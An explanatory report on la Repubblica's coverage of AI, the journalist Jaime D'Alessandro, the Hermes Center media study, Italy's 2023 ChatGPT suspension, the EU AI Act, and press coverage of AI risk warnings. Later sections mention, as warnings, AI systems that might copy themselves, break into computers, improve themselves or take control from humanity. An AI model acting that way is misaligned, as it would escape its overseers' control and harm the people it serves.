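# Jaime D'Alessandro's coverage of AI and its risks in la Repubblica

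## Jaime D'Alessandro and la Repubblica's coverage of AI

Jaime D'Alessandro is a technology journalist at la Repubblica, one of Italy's main national newspapers. D'Alessandro reports on generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech on request), the companies that build it, and its regulation and risks. In spring 2023 ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, was unavailable to Italian users for some weeks after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against it. A year later the European Union adopted the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence.

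D'Alessandro covered other subjects before AI. A la Repubblica page dated 25 March 2019 lists a related article under D'Alessandro's byline about an Italian "eye" that would monitor the Earth's health. The headline beside it announces a "guardian of the Earth" going into orbit, so the eye was probably a satellite. The year D'Alessandro joined the paper is unconfirmed, as are any books, podcasts or festival appearances.

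### The newspaper and its owners

Eugenio Scalfari founded la Repubblica in 1976. It is now Italy's second-largest general-interest daily by combined print and digital circulation. Carrer and Chiusi (2026), in *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, cite 2025 survey data that put its average daily readership at 1.377 million, behind Corriere della Sera and the sports paper La Gazzetta dello Sport. About 907,000 people read the printed copy and 528,000 the digital replica, with some evidently reading both.

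La Repubblica has a technology section on its website and a technology brand, Italian Tech. SMAU's *Andrea Frollà*, a speaker biography from a trade fair, names Italian Tech and Green&Blue among the titles of la Repubblica and its publisher, GEDI. Italian Tech publishes lists and profiles as well as news. On 8 March 2024, for example, the technology section presented Italian Tech's list of women who develop, teach or promote AI in Italy (la Repubblica, 2024).

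Exor, the holding company of the Agnelli family's heirs, owned GEDI until 2026, when it sold the company to Antenna Group, a Greek media company. In a joint statement with the streaming service Dazn, carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria* on 26 June 2026, Antenna already described the acquisition as recent. The communications regulator, Agcom, approved the sale, according to Zazoom's *Gedi il via libera di Agcom ai greci* (2026), a digest of a news report from the end of July.

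GEDI was in poor shape when the Greek group Antenna bought it. Mannelli (2026) reported in *Gedi, ultimo bilancio Exor in rosso* that GEDI took in €363.4 million in 2025 and that only its radio stations made a profit. La Repubblica could lose a further €30 million in 2026, according to the rival daily Domani in *La Repubblica senza pace, Orfeo si dimette*. The paper's editor, Mario Orfeo, resigned in July to join another newspaper group. GEDI responded by promising investment and continuity with the paper's tradition, in a statement published in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Gedi*. Three days later, the deputy editor Stefano Cappellini became interim editor, as Caruso (2026) reported in *È arrivata la Orfeo-exit!*. Antenna also wants to launch a CNN-branded news channel. In *Il canale stretto del Gruppo greco Antenna*, Gambaro (2026) considers the plan bold and doubts it will be profitable.

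Nearly everything critics and researchers have written about la Repubblica and technology concerns the paper under Exor. It would be a mistake to apply their judgments to its AI coverage under the new owner without checking whether they still hold.

### GEDI's dealings with AI companies

La Repubblica's publisher, GEDI, has commercial ties to companies that its journalists write about. In September 2024 GEDI and OpenAI announced an agreement to bring content from GEDI's newspapers into ChatGPT. That November the Garante formally warned GEDI that giving OpenAI its archives, which are full of personal data, could breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Such warnings concern planned uses of data and carry no fine. This one was still awkward for GEDI, because the authority that had acted against ChatGPT in 2023 was now cautioning it about a deal with ChatGPT's maker, and la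 Repubblica had to cover both.

GEDI and Microsoft were in dispute over payment for newspaper content that Microsoft's search engine Bing reproduced. On 25 July 2024 Agcom set the compensation Microsoft owed GEDI at about $791,000 for 2021 and 2022 together. It was Agcom's first such decision. Its rules, which implement an EU copyright directive, entitle publishers to payment for even the very short extract beneath a search result. The sum is well under one per cent of GEDI's annual revenue, but the right to payment matters a good deal to a publisher whose articles are used by search engines and chatbots.

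Carrer and Chiusi note that la Repubblica covered the case at length and stressed the need to rebalance relations between platforms and publishers. Across the four newspapers they examined, journalists usually presented the risks of AI as potential and its benefits as real, except on copyright, where newspapers are themselves the injured party. La Repubblica has a reason to press technology companies hard on payment for content and, since the OpenAI agreement, a reason to want one of those companies as a partner. This does not prove that an editor at the paper softened or sharpened any particular article.

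### The Hermes Center study

The fullest evidence on how la Repubblica writes about AI comes from that same study, which the journalists and researchers Laura Carrer and Fabio Chiusi published in July 2026 for the Hermes Center, a digital rights campaign group. Open Society Foundations supported the work. Carrer and Chiusi collected 563 articles from the print editions of four dailies between 1 May and 15 August 2024. They recorded each article's date, page, section, type, headline and byline. They also identified its dominant frame, the angle that makes some aspects of the subject prominent and leaves others out. Finally, they noted which companies and institutions appeared, how the writer treated them, and which keywords were attached to AI.

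They had first planned to cover a full year. Access to archives and the labour involved forced them to cut this down, and the four samples do not cover quite the same dates:

| Newspaper | Period in 2024 | Articles | Articles per day (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corriere della Sera | two months | 200 | 3.3 |
| Il Sole 24 Ore (business daily) | 1 May to 31 July | 211 | 2.3 |
| Il Giornale (conservative daily) | 1 May to 15 August | 97 | 0.9 |
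| la Repubblica | 1 May to 31 July | 54 or 56 | 0.6 |

The study gives two figures for la Repubblica: 56 in the chapter text and 54 in the summary box at the start of the chapter. Subtracting the figures for the other three newspapers from the total of 563 leaves 55, which matches neither. The discrepancy is harmless, but the low count is notable because la Repubblica printed less about AI than Il Giornale, a much thinner newspaper.

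The search method may explain some of that gap. The researchers searched Il Sole 24 Ore through a digital archive but looked through printed copies of la Repubblica in a Milan library, which they acknowledge carries a higher risk of missing articles. But a few missed articles would not bring la Repubblica's count close to Corriere della Sera's.

The authors judged what la Repubblica did print to be more critical than the rest. Il Sole 24 Ore treated AI mainly as something for firms and public offices to adopt and manage. La Repubblica more often treated it as a field of conflict, and above all as a question of who holds power over it. Several articles dealt with antitrust investigations into Nvidia and Microsoft. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, the paper covered the episode as a story about Europe's dependence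 on a few American cloud providers. Sara Scarafia interviewed the technology critic Evgeny Morozov on the subject, under a headline in which he described governments as slaves of big tech.

Culture and authenticity made up another large part of the sample. The paper gave full pages to Scarlett Johansson's complaint that an OpenAI voice resembled hers. It also reported how a Ferrari manager took a call from someone using an AI copy of the chief executive's voice, and exposed the caller by asking which book the chief executive had recommended. Coverage of jobs included both fear of replacement and talk of training and higher productivity.

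Carrer and Chiusi are not entirely consistent about how far this criticism goes. In their summary, they describe la Repubblica's perspective as coherently more critical, but in the chapter itself they write that the newspaper does not always make conflict its dominant or coherent theme. The second description fits their examples better. One headline in the sample said that hasty rules should not hold AI back, a view of the AI Act that they found very close to Il Sole's.

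The authors found no real debate about the Act itself in any of the four newspapers, and la Repubblica discussed it less explicitly than the others did. When its writers mentioned regulation, they tended to argue that Europe had done well to act as referee and should now become a player too. The authors describe their sample as following the Act's entry into force, but the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the day after the la Repubblica sample ends. The sample therefore covers the law's final approval but misses anything the paper printed when it took effect.

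Other subjects appeared even less often. Of the 563 articles, 141 mentioned effects on work, 17 the climate and 16 the use of AI in war. La Repubblica wrote more about companies harvesting personal data than about state surveillance, and rarely mentioned gender.

La Repubblica gave space mostly to prominent people. These included managers but also critical economists and philosophers, such as Daron Acemoğlu and Mariarosaria Taddeo, so its elite voices were more sceptical than Il Sole's. Workers and others whom AI might harm seldom spoke for themselves. Scholars and columnists described their situation instead, and civil-society organisations did not appear regularly.

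The authors use "critical" to mean reporting on harms that existing AI systems already cause. They have little patience with existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Discussing Il Giornale, they call that way of presenting AI more philosophical and emotional than scientific. Their high rating of la Repubblica therefore reflects its scrutiny of corporate power, not whether or how carefully it reports warnings about loss of control.

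The study also excludes supplements and online-only material, and it warns against generalising from four print editions to the Italian media, or even to everything those four titles published. The Italian Tech list of women in AI shows how much this can matter. It appeared on the website less than two months before the sample begins, yet a reader who knew only the print study would conclude that la Repubblica had almost no interest in women and AI.

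### A charge of promoting Silicon Valley

Terzogiornale, an Italian online publication, takes a much harsher view of the paper in a polemic that calls la Repubblica a "house organ" of the big Silicon Valley platforms. The article was a response to Italian Tech Week, a series of talks in Turin whose speakers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Airbnb's Brian Chesky. It mentions Google's Bard chatbot and a labour dispute then under way in Hollywood, which suggests it was written in 2023, well before the Hermes Center sample and while Exor still owned la Repubblica.

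Terzogiornale begins its argument in the 1970s with L'Espresso, the weekly that gave rise to la Repubblica and combined reformist politics with free-market economics. It sees the same split in the modern daily, which defends civil rights against the right but sides with the monopolies on technology. On this account, GEDI is both a customer and a promoter of Google, Apple and Microsoft. At Turin the founders talked about innovation unchallenged, and the discussion of AI was reduced to a science-fiction contest between humans and machines. The article argues that this framing suits the companies because they can then reassure everyone that a human programmer stands behind each algorithm. It leaves out who controls the systems and on what terms society might negotiate over them.

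This is hard to reconcile with a run of print articles about antitrust cases and the cloud oligopoly, but the two critiques rest on different material. Terzogiornale judged a conference and the publisher's business ties without examining a body of news articles. Carrer and Chiusi read the news pages but left out the supplements and the website, where much of Italian Tech's output probably appears. A publisher can host Altman on stage in September and print Morozov the following July. "House organ" is wrong as a description of the printed newspaper in mid-2024, but it may be a fair complaint about GEDI's events, and the print study cannot refute that complaint.

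The Hermes Center researchers found that la Repubblica favors stories that set humans against machines, including one with a headline calling AI "our worst enemy". Terzogiornale regards similar drama as a distraction from questions of ownership. Both also criticize the lack of voices from people affected by AI.

### The archive and the single author

Neither critique assesses D'Alessandro. Terzogiornale does not mention him, and the Hermes Center chapter on la Repubblica evaluates the newspaper as a whole, crediting individual pieces to Scarafia and Gabriele Romagnoli. It would be unfair to apply either verdict to D'Alessandro, since his articles may not be in the sample.

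D'Alessandro's printed articles are hard to count because la Repubblica has no historical archive of its digitised print issues that subscribers can search. A new subscriber can open only the ten issues before the subscription began, so Carrer and Chiusi had to work in the Biblioteca Braidense in Milan. Counting one journalist's printed articles since 2023 would mean going through the paper there day by day. For the summer of 2024, Carrer and Chiusi could count D'Alessandro's articles from their own data, because they noted the byline of every article they coded. The website is easier to access but less stable. They point out that headlines change, editors update the text, and some articles disappear from search results.

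## Coverage of Italy's ChatGPT suspension and the EU AI Act

There is no readily available article under D'Alessandro's byline about the ChatGPT suspension or the AI Act. The closest is a report on AI and religion that la Repubblica published on 22 March 2023, eight days before the Garante's order and while the EU was still negotiating the Act. It is about who should set limits on AI and how precise they need to be.

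### D'Alessandro on rules for AI

The report by D'Alessandro (2023) begins with an Arthur C. Clarke story in which two American technicians install a computer in a Buddhist monastery for monks who want it to list all the names of God. It then turns to the Vatican, where Pope Francis had spoken in January 2023 about "algorethics", meaning ethical reflection on the use of algorithms. His audience included Jewish and Muslim representatives, who were joining the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a declaration that the Vatican, the Italian government, the UN's food agency, Microsoft and IBM had signed in 2020.

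D'Alessandro is not very impressed by the declaration and calls its six principles, which include transparency, impartiality and privacy, sensible but so generic that it is hard to imagine anyone refusing to sign. The alliance between religions seems more significant to D'Alessandro, as much for its diplomacy as for its ethics. Its members agree that AI needs limits and that the companies cannot set them alone.

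Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would judge an AI system only by what it does. Others want to be able to inspect how it arrives at its output, which conflicts with AI companies' efforts to protect their intellectual property. D'Alessandro does not take a side, but warns that any regulation will have serious effects on a fast-growing business.

The article's main source is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches the ethics of technology at the Gregorian University in Rome. He says that ethics is not enough without laws, self-regulation by AI developers and protection of privacy. D'Alessandro similarly concludes that it is easy to agree on declarations of intent, but that sooner or later somebody will have to decide what is lawful. The article does not mention the Garante, and it mentions ChatGPT mostly as the tool a rabbi in New York State had used to write a sermon.

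### The order and the nine conditions

Two days before that article appeared, a bug in ChatGPT had leaked user data. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an urgent order requiring OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while the inquiry ran.

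The Garante announced the order the next day, Friday. ANSA's *Privacy watchdog blocks ChatGPT for illegal data harvesting* (2023) gave two of the regulator's grounds, that OpenAI had not told users, or the other people whose data it had gathered, what it was doing, and that it had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on such a scale to train its models. The second charge was more serious because the GDPR lets a company use personal data only for one of a short list of reasons, such as consent or a contract. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT's answers sometimes contained inaccurate personal data and that the service had no system for checking users' ages.

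SaronnoNews' *ChatGPT e privacy* (2023) reported on 1 April that OpenAI had closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and refunded paying customers. OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to propose a meeting, and they talked by video on 5 April. OpenAI then asked the Garante to revoke the order. The Garante's full panel ratified it on 8 April and, on 11 April, set out the conditions OpenAI had to meet for the order to be suspended.

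Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to people in Italy before they registered. It had to let people whose data it had obtained elsewhere, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of that data. It also had to let them have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. Finally, it had to add an age gate that turned away users who said they were under 18.

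The most technical condition concerned OpenAI's legal basis for training on users' data. OpenAI had relied on its contract with users, but the Garante told it to rely instead on either consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without asking first if its reasons outweigh the person's rights, but the person can object. So the Garante also required a tool for users to object, in case OpenAI chose legitimate interest.

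Two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante. It had until 31 May to submit a plan for real age verification, to keep out children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent.

These terms were fairly mild, since none required OpenAI to retrain its model or to remove Italians' data from it unless somebody asked. Stanzione said in an interview a week later that ChatGPT could return if OpenAI took "useful steps", according to Reuters' *Italy to allow ChatGPT to return if OpenAI takes 'useful steps'* (2023). ChatGPT came back on 28 April, two days before the deadline. An OpenAI spokesman told ANSA that the company had "met or clarified" the points at issue (*ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023).

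### Was it a ban?

Strictly speaking, the Garante limited OpenAI's processing of data but did not order it to switch ChatGPT off. OpenAI closed access. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) made this point in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, against commentators who had described the order as blocking the service.

But the Garante had described it that way too. The headline of the English version of its press release, *Artificial intelligence*, includes "the Garante blocks ChatGPT". The local news site VareseNews ran the Italian text under a headline with the same verb, *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023). In Il Foglio (2023), Lucio Scudiero went further and wrote of ChatGPT being banned from Italy. OpenAI later said that the Garante had "ordered us to stop offering ChatGPT", in a statement carried by AP's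 *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It is hard to blame reporters for their choice of word when the regulator and the company used similar terms.

The legal distinction also mattered less in practice than Azzollini's argument implies. ChatGPT cannot serve account holders without handling data about them. Its training text mixes information about people in Italy with information about everyone else, and nobody could easily separate the two. OpenAI therefore had few ways to obey the order quickly other than closing the service in Italy.

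A contributor to *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on the mailing list of the Nexa Center in Turin, also suspected a commercial motive. In the contributor's view, OpenAI left Italy at once, without arguing over the law, to keep the goodwill of users who were training its models for free. This is a guess, but OpenAI sent an email on the first working day after the announcement, which is consistent with wanting to settle quickly.

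"Suspension" is a better word than "ban" because the order was provisional from the start, and OpenAI could restore the service by publishing notices, adding an age gate and giving people some control over their data. "Ban" suggests that Italy had judged the technology too dangerous to allow.

La Repubblica's coverage also strayed from data protection. On 3 April it published an interview whose web address includes the Italian word for "block". Fioretti quoted a passage from it to the Nexa list in *Intanto, su Repubblica*. The interviewer asked about the recent open letter from Elon Musk and others on the dangers of AI, and the interviewee imagined a ChatGPT that became conscious and left to solve global warming instead of answering questions. Fioretti mocked this by comparing it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Fioretti names neither the interviewer nor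 the interviewee, so there is no basis for crediting the piece to D'Alessandro. The quoted passage treats the suspension only as an occasion to discuss conscious machines, though the rest of the interview may well have dealt with privacy.

### Should one country have acted alone?

Supporters of the order mostly argued that somebody had to enforce the law. A contributor to Univrmagazine, the University of Verona's magazine, wrote that Italy was ahead of its neighbours because an independent authority there could suspend activities that broke European rules. This is slightly inaccurate, since every national data protection authority in the EU has that power under Article 58 of the GDPR. Italy stood out because its authority, the Garante, used it. The contributor also noted that OpenAI had started talks rather than protesting.

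On the Nexa list, the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli called the decision formally beyond reproach. Another subscriber, who signed only as Alessandro (2023), asked in reply whether it was legal to get around the block with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. This subscriber thought the situation was already out of control and that teaching people digital skills was the only solution likely to work.

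The main objection was that the GDPR is the same law everywhere in the EU. If ChatGPT broke it in Italy, it presumably broke it in France too, yet only people in Italy lost access. If each national authority acted on its own reading and timetable, companies would face different demands under what is meant to be a single law. The GDPR tries to prevent this by giving the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office in the spring of 2023, so the Garante was free to act first.

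The April conditions give this criticism some support. The Garante required OpenAI to offer the objection and correction tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so the company could have complied without offering them to people in Germany or Spain whose data had been used to train the same model.

Mezza (2023), in *La solitudine del Garante*, worried instead that one country's privacy office is too weak for the job. Mezza wanted journalists, doctors, lawyers, public bodies and universities to negotiate over how generative AI is programmed and used. This proposal is more ambitious than anything in the Garante's nine conditions, but it depends on institutions that, unlike the Garante, had no power to make OpenAI negotiate.

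Scudiero pointed to a practical difficulty with age checks. In early 2021 the Garante had imposed a similar measure on TikTok, and lifted it after the company promised to strengthen its checks. According to the Garante's announcement, TikTok would consider using AI to identify children under 13. Enforcing privacy law against an AI company might therefore lead to more use of AI, and probably to more analysis of personal data.

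Other critics thought the GDPR was out of date for this kind of technology. In an earlier interview, which SaronnoNews reprinted during the suspension, Stanzione had argued that law should not chase each new technology and that the GDPR can adapt because it relies more on principles than on detailed rules. Events in spring 2023 partly support this view. The 2016 regulation was enough to make OpenAI provide notices and objection tools within a month, but the harder question of whether the original training had been lawful took much longer.

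### The fine and the court case

The Garante's inquiry continued after ChatGPT came back. In January 2024 it notified OpenAI that it had found breaches of the GDPR (Chan, 2024, *ChatGPT accused of violating EU data privacy rules by Italian regulators*). It adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. It ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign, according to its press release (Garante Privacy, 2024). The Garante had first demanded a campaign by May 2023.

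On the central question, the decision found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users about it. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal. By then it had set up a European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority became responsible for any continuing violations. For OpenAI, at least, this closed the gap in the rules that had let Italy act alone.

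OpenAI brought a case against the Garante in 2025, almost certainly to challenge the fine, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026), with Damiana Colla as judge, has given judgment. That judgment and any appeal need to be checked before the €15 million is cited as a settled penalty.

### The AI Act since 2023

La Repubblica discussed the Act less explicitly than the other dailies in the Hermes Center study. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, after D'Alessandro's report, and the Commission welcomed it on 9 December in *Soddisfazione della Commissione per l'accordo politico sulla legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2023). Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, according to Scorza and Massimi's *AI Act*. Guido Scorza was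 one of the four members of the Garante who took part in the April 2023 decision on ChatGPT.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, as Carlone explains in *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). It prohibits some uses and puts strict duties on others that it classes as high-risk. D'Alessandro had said that this kind of concrete line between lawful and unlawful would have to come.

Setting the rules did not settle who would enforce them, a doubt Razzante (2024) raised in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano le regole. Ora si capirà chi le applica* two days after Parliament's vote. In December 2025, members of the European and national parliaments were still exchanging views on enforcement and on whether their institutions were ready, according to the agenda in a dossier from the Italian Senate.

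In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the AI Act. Carrer and Chiusi trace it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The proposal would postpone the Act's duties on high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. It would also amend the GDPR to make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interest when training AI on personal data. Legitimate interest was one of the two legal grounds the Garante had left OpenAI in April 2023.

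Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in May 2026. L'Indipendente's *L'Ai Act ancora non c'è, ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026) criticized the EU for loosening rules that mostly had not yet taken effect. The Italian regulator AGCOM's *Rapporto del Comitato sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) has a section on the Act's "crisis phase" and another on whether it will remain unfinished. On 19 November 2026, IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, ran a headline warning that the Digital Omnibus might face delays. Since the package also covers the GDPR, the warning may concern that part rather than the changes to the AI Act.

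## Coverage of AI risk warnings and interviews, 2023 to 2026

Three public warnings in spring 2023 brought existential risk from AI into the newspapers. In March an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google. At the end of May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

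No article or interview by D'Alessandro about these warnings, or the later ones covered below, is readily available. La Repubblica's archive is hard to search, so some may well exist. The report on AI and religion came out on 22 March 2023, the date on the open letter, but the letter only became public about a week later. The report therefore doesn't show what D'Alessandro thought of a pause.

Two colleagues, Pier Luigi Pisa and Antonello Guerrera, did cover the debate. IHU Unisinos, a Brazilian institute that republishes la Repubblica articles in Portuguese, carried a report by Pisa from October 2023 and an interview by Guerrera from February 2025, both centered on Hinton.

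Deutsche Welle (2023) reported on 2 May that Hinton said he had resigned so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on his employer. He regretted devoting his career to the technology, and consoled himself with the "normal" excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. At that point the emphasis was on people using AI maliciously.

### Pisa on the scientists' proposals

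On 24 October, Pisa (2023) reported on the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Hinton wrote it with Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and 22 others, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Pisa's central claim is that these scholars had moved from the apocalyptic alarms of the preceding months to offering concrete solutions.

Under the proposals, companies would spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety and ethical use. Governments would register AI models, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and monitor the use of supercomputers. They would also be ready to license the development of certain systems, and to halt it if a system showed worrying capabilities. Developers and owners of the most advanced AI would be legally liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

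But Pisa's report overstates the contrast with the earlier alarms. The March letter, whose signatories included Bengio and Harari, had already called for a pause of a stated length, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power. Readers of the report would think these ideas were new in October.

The Portuguese text misstates one proposal by giving governments access to advanced systems before their "development". The scientists wanted access before deployment, so that regulators could check whether a system could copy itself, break into computers or help spread dangerous pathogens. The translator, rather than Pisa, may have made the error.

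Pisa relies on a long quotation from the paper for evidence. The scientists wrote that in 2019 GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not reliably count to ten, while four years later AI systems were writing software and producing photorealistic images. They saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. That view has held up well, but fast progress does not by itself show that people will lose control of AI. Pisa says little about why the scientists feared this might happen, beyond quoting their remark that larger systems develop abilities and behaviours nobody programmed.

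Pisa also complains about secrecy, saying that OpenAI is open only in name and that ChatGPT is a "black box" whose workings nobody knows, unlike open-source AI, whose code anyone can read and change. This conflates company secrecy with the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour. Publishing everything about a model makes research easier, but researchers will still struggle to explain why it gives a particular answer, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training and not from instructions that a person wrote. D'Alessandro's March report had also touched on AI companies' secrecy.

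Harari gets more space than any other signatory. Pisa connects the proposal on liability with Harari's demand for 20 years in prison for anyone who uses AI to create "fake people". At a UN meeting in Geneva, Harari had argued that trust would collapse if people could not tell a human from an imitation, and that democracies might not survive it. The connection is loose, since the paper proposed holding companies responsible for foreseeable damage, while Harari wanted to jail people for a specific kind of deception.

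The only dissenter is Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun had told the Financial Times that AI would never be a threat to humans. Pisa notes that this interview came out on 19 October, some days before the paper, so LeCun was not replying to it. But Pisa gives LeCun's conclusion without his reasons, so readers can judge it only by the standing of the three prizewinners, two of whom disagree with the third.

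Pisa quotes nobody from OpenAI or from a government, although most of the proposals were addressed to one or the other. Pisa also doesn't mention the AI Act, which EU negotiators were then trying to finish. Italian readers might have wanted to know which of these measures the EU was about to adopt.

### Guerrera's interview with Hinton

Guerrera (2025) interviewed Hinton, then 77, at Hinton's office at the University of Toronto, and la Repubblica published the interview on 12 February 2025. By then Hinton had a Nobel Prize in physics, and governments had become less keen on regulating AI. The United States and the United Kingdom had just refused to sign the joint declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

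Guerrera first asked what had happened in Paris. Hinton called US Vice-President JD Vance's speech absurd nonsense that showed total ignorance of the dangers. As an example, he said Vance was wrong to think that regulating AI means killing it, because regulation would have no negative effect. When Guerrera asked why, Hinton replied that AI could be very useful in medicine and for the environment, and that it should be developed safely.

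This does not answer the question, because rules can slow AI down or favour large companies that can afford lawyers even if AI is useful and worth making safe. Hinton could have argued that the rules' benefits outweigh these drawbacks, which is much easier to defend. Guerrera did not press him and moved on to the politics.

There, Hinton said that the Trump administration did not care about making AI safe because it was allied with the big technology companies, and that Vance had threatened countries that tried to regulate them. Guerrera pointed out that Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and had passed a law imposing strict controls on online content. Hinton agreed that Britain's reversal was strange but declined to guess at the reasons. He thought the country could no longer pretend to take AI safety seriously.

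Asked by Guerrera about the consequences, Hinton said he expected more criminals to use AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure in the short term, along with more fake news and manipulation of opinion, and weapons that select whom to kill autonomously. "Very reassuring", Guerrera remarked. In the long term, Hinton feared that AI would at some point take control of everything, to humanity's detriment.

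Hinton's long-term fear needed a follow-up question, but it gets only a single sentence in the interview. The interview does not cover how AI might take control, how likely he thinks that is, or when it could happen. Other experts, including LeCun, disagree with him on these points. The short-term dangers are easier to believe because people were already using AI to cause some of them, but they do not make the long-term one more likely.

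Guerrera's introduction is also more dramatic than the conversation. Guerrera writes that, in Hinton's view, leaving AI to global anarchy would set humanity on a path to extinction, and that Hinton has never ruled out something like *The Terminator*. Hinton mentions neither extinction nor the film in the answers that follow. He has spoken of extinction elsewhere, so the introduction does not misrepresent him, but a reader could easily mistake it for a summary of what he had just told Guerrera.

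Guerrera came closest to offering an opposing view near the end, when he raised Vice-President Vance's objection to involving China in AI, which Vance and Trump considered a security threat. Hinton said he had no firm opinion, though he had generally found it useful to involve Beijing, and tried to end the call. Guerrera asked one more question, about the dispute between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over OpenAI. Hinton sided with Musk on keeping OpenAI a non-profit but said he disagreed with him about almost everything else.

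### Warnings from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 la Repubblica covered two warnings from people at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The news aggregator Libero 24x7 lists both articles without a byline, so neither can be credited to D'Alessandro.

The first appeared in the technology section on 10 September, under the headline *IA, le dimissioni shock del ricercatore di Anthropic*. It covered the "shock resignation" of a researcher who warned that humanity was at risk. As with Hinton in 2023, giving up the job made the warning more newsworthy and probably more credible, since the researcher had something to lose. According to the summary on Libero 24x7, many people are worried about AI but nobody can risk slowing down. Companies often use this argument to justify carrying on, but it is open to dispute. The March 2023 letter was based on the opposite assumption,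 that laboratories could stop together.

*Il co-fondatore di Anthropic* appeared the following week. Its headline quotes a co-founder as saying there is little time before AI develops out of control. Libero's tags identify him as Jack Clark and also mention the BBC, so la Repubblica was probably relaying a BBC interview. The summary describes Anthropic as one of the AI developers most active in calling for stricter oversight, and mentions the company's warning earlier in 2026 that increasingly capable systems might eventually improve themselves.

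Unlike the researcher who resigned, Clark was warning about a technology that his own company was still building. He knows a great deal about it, and Anthropic also stands to gain from a reputation for caution. The obvious question for him is why Anthropic keeps building it if there is so little time.
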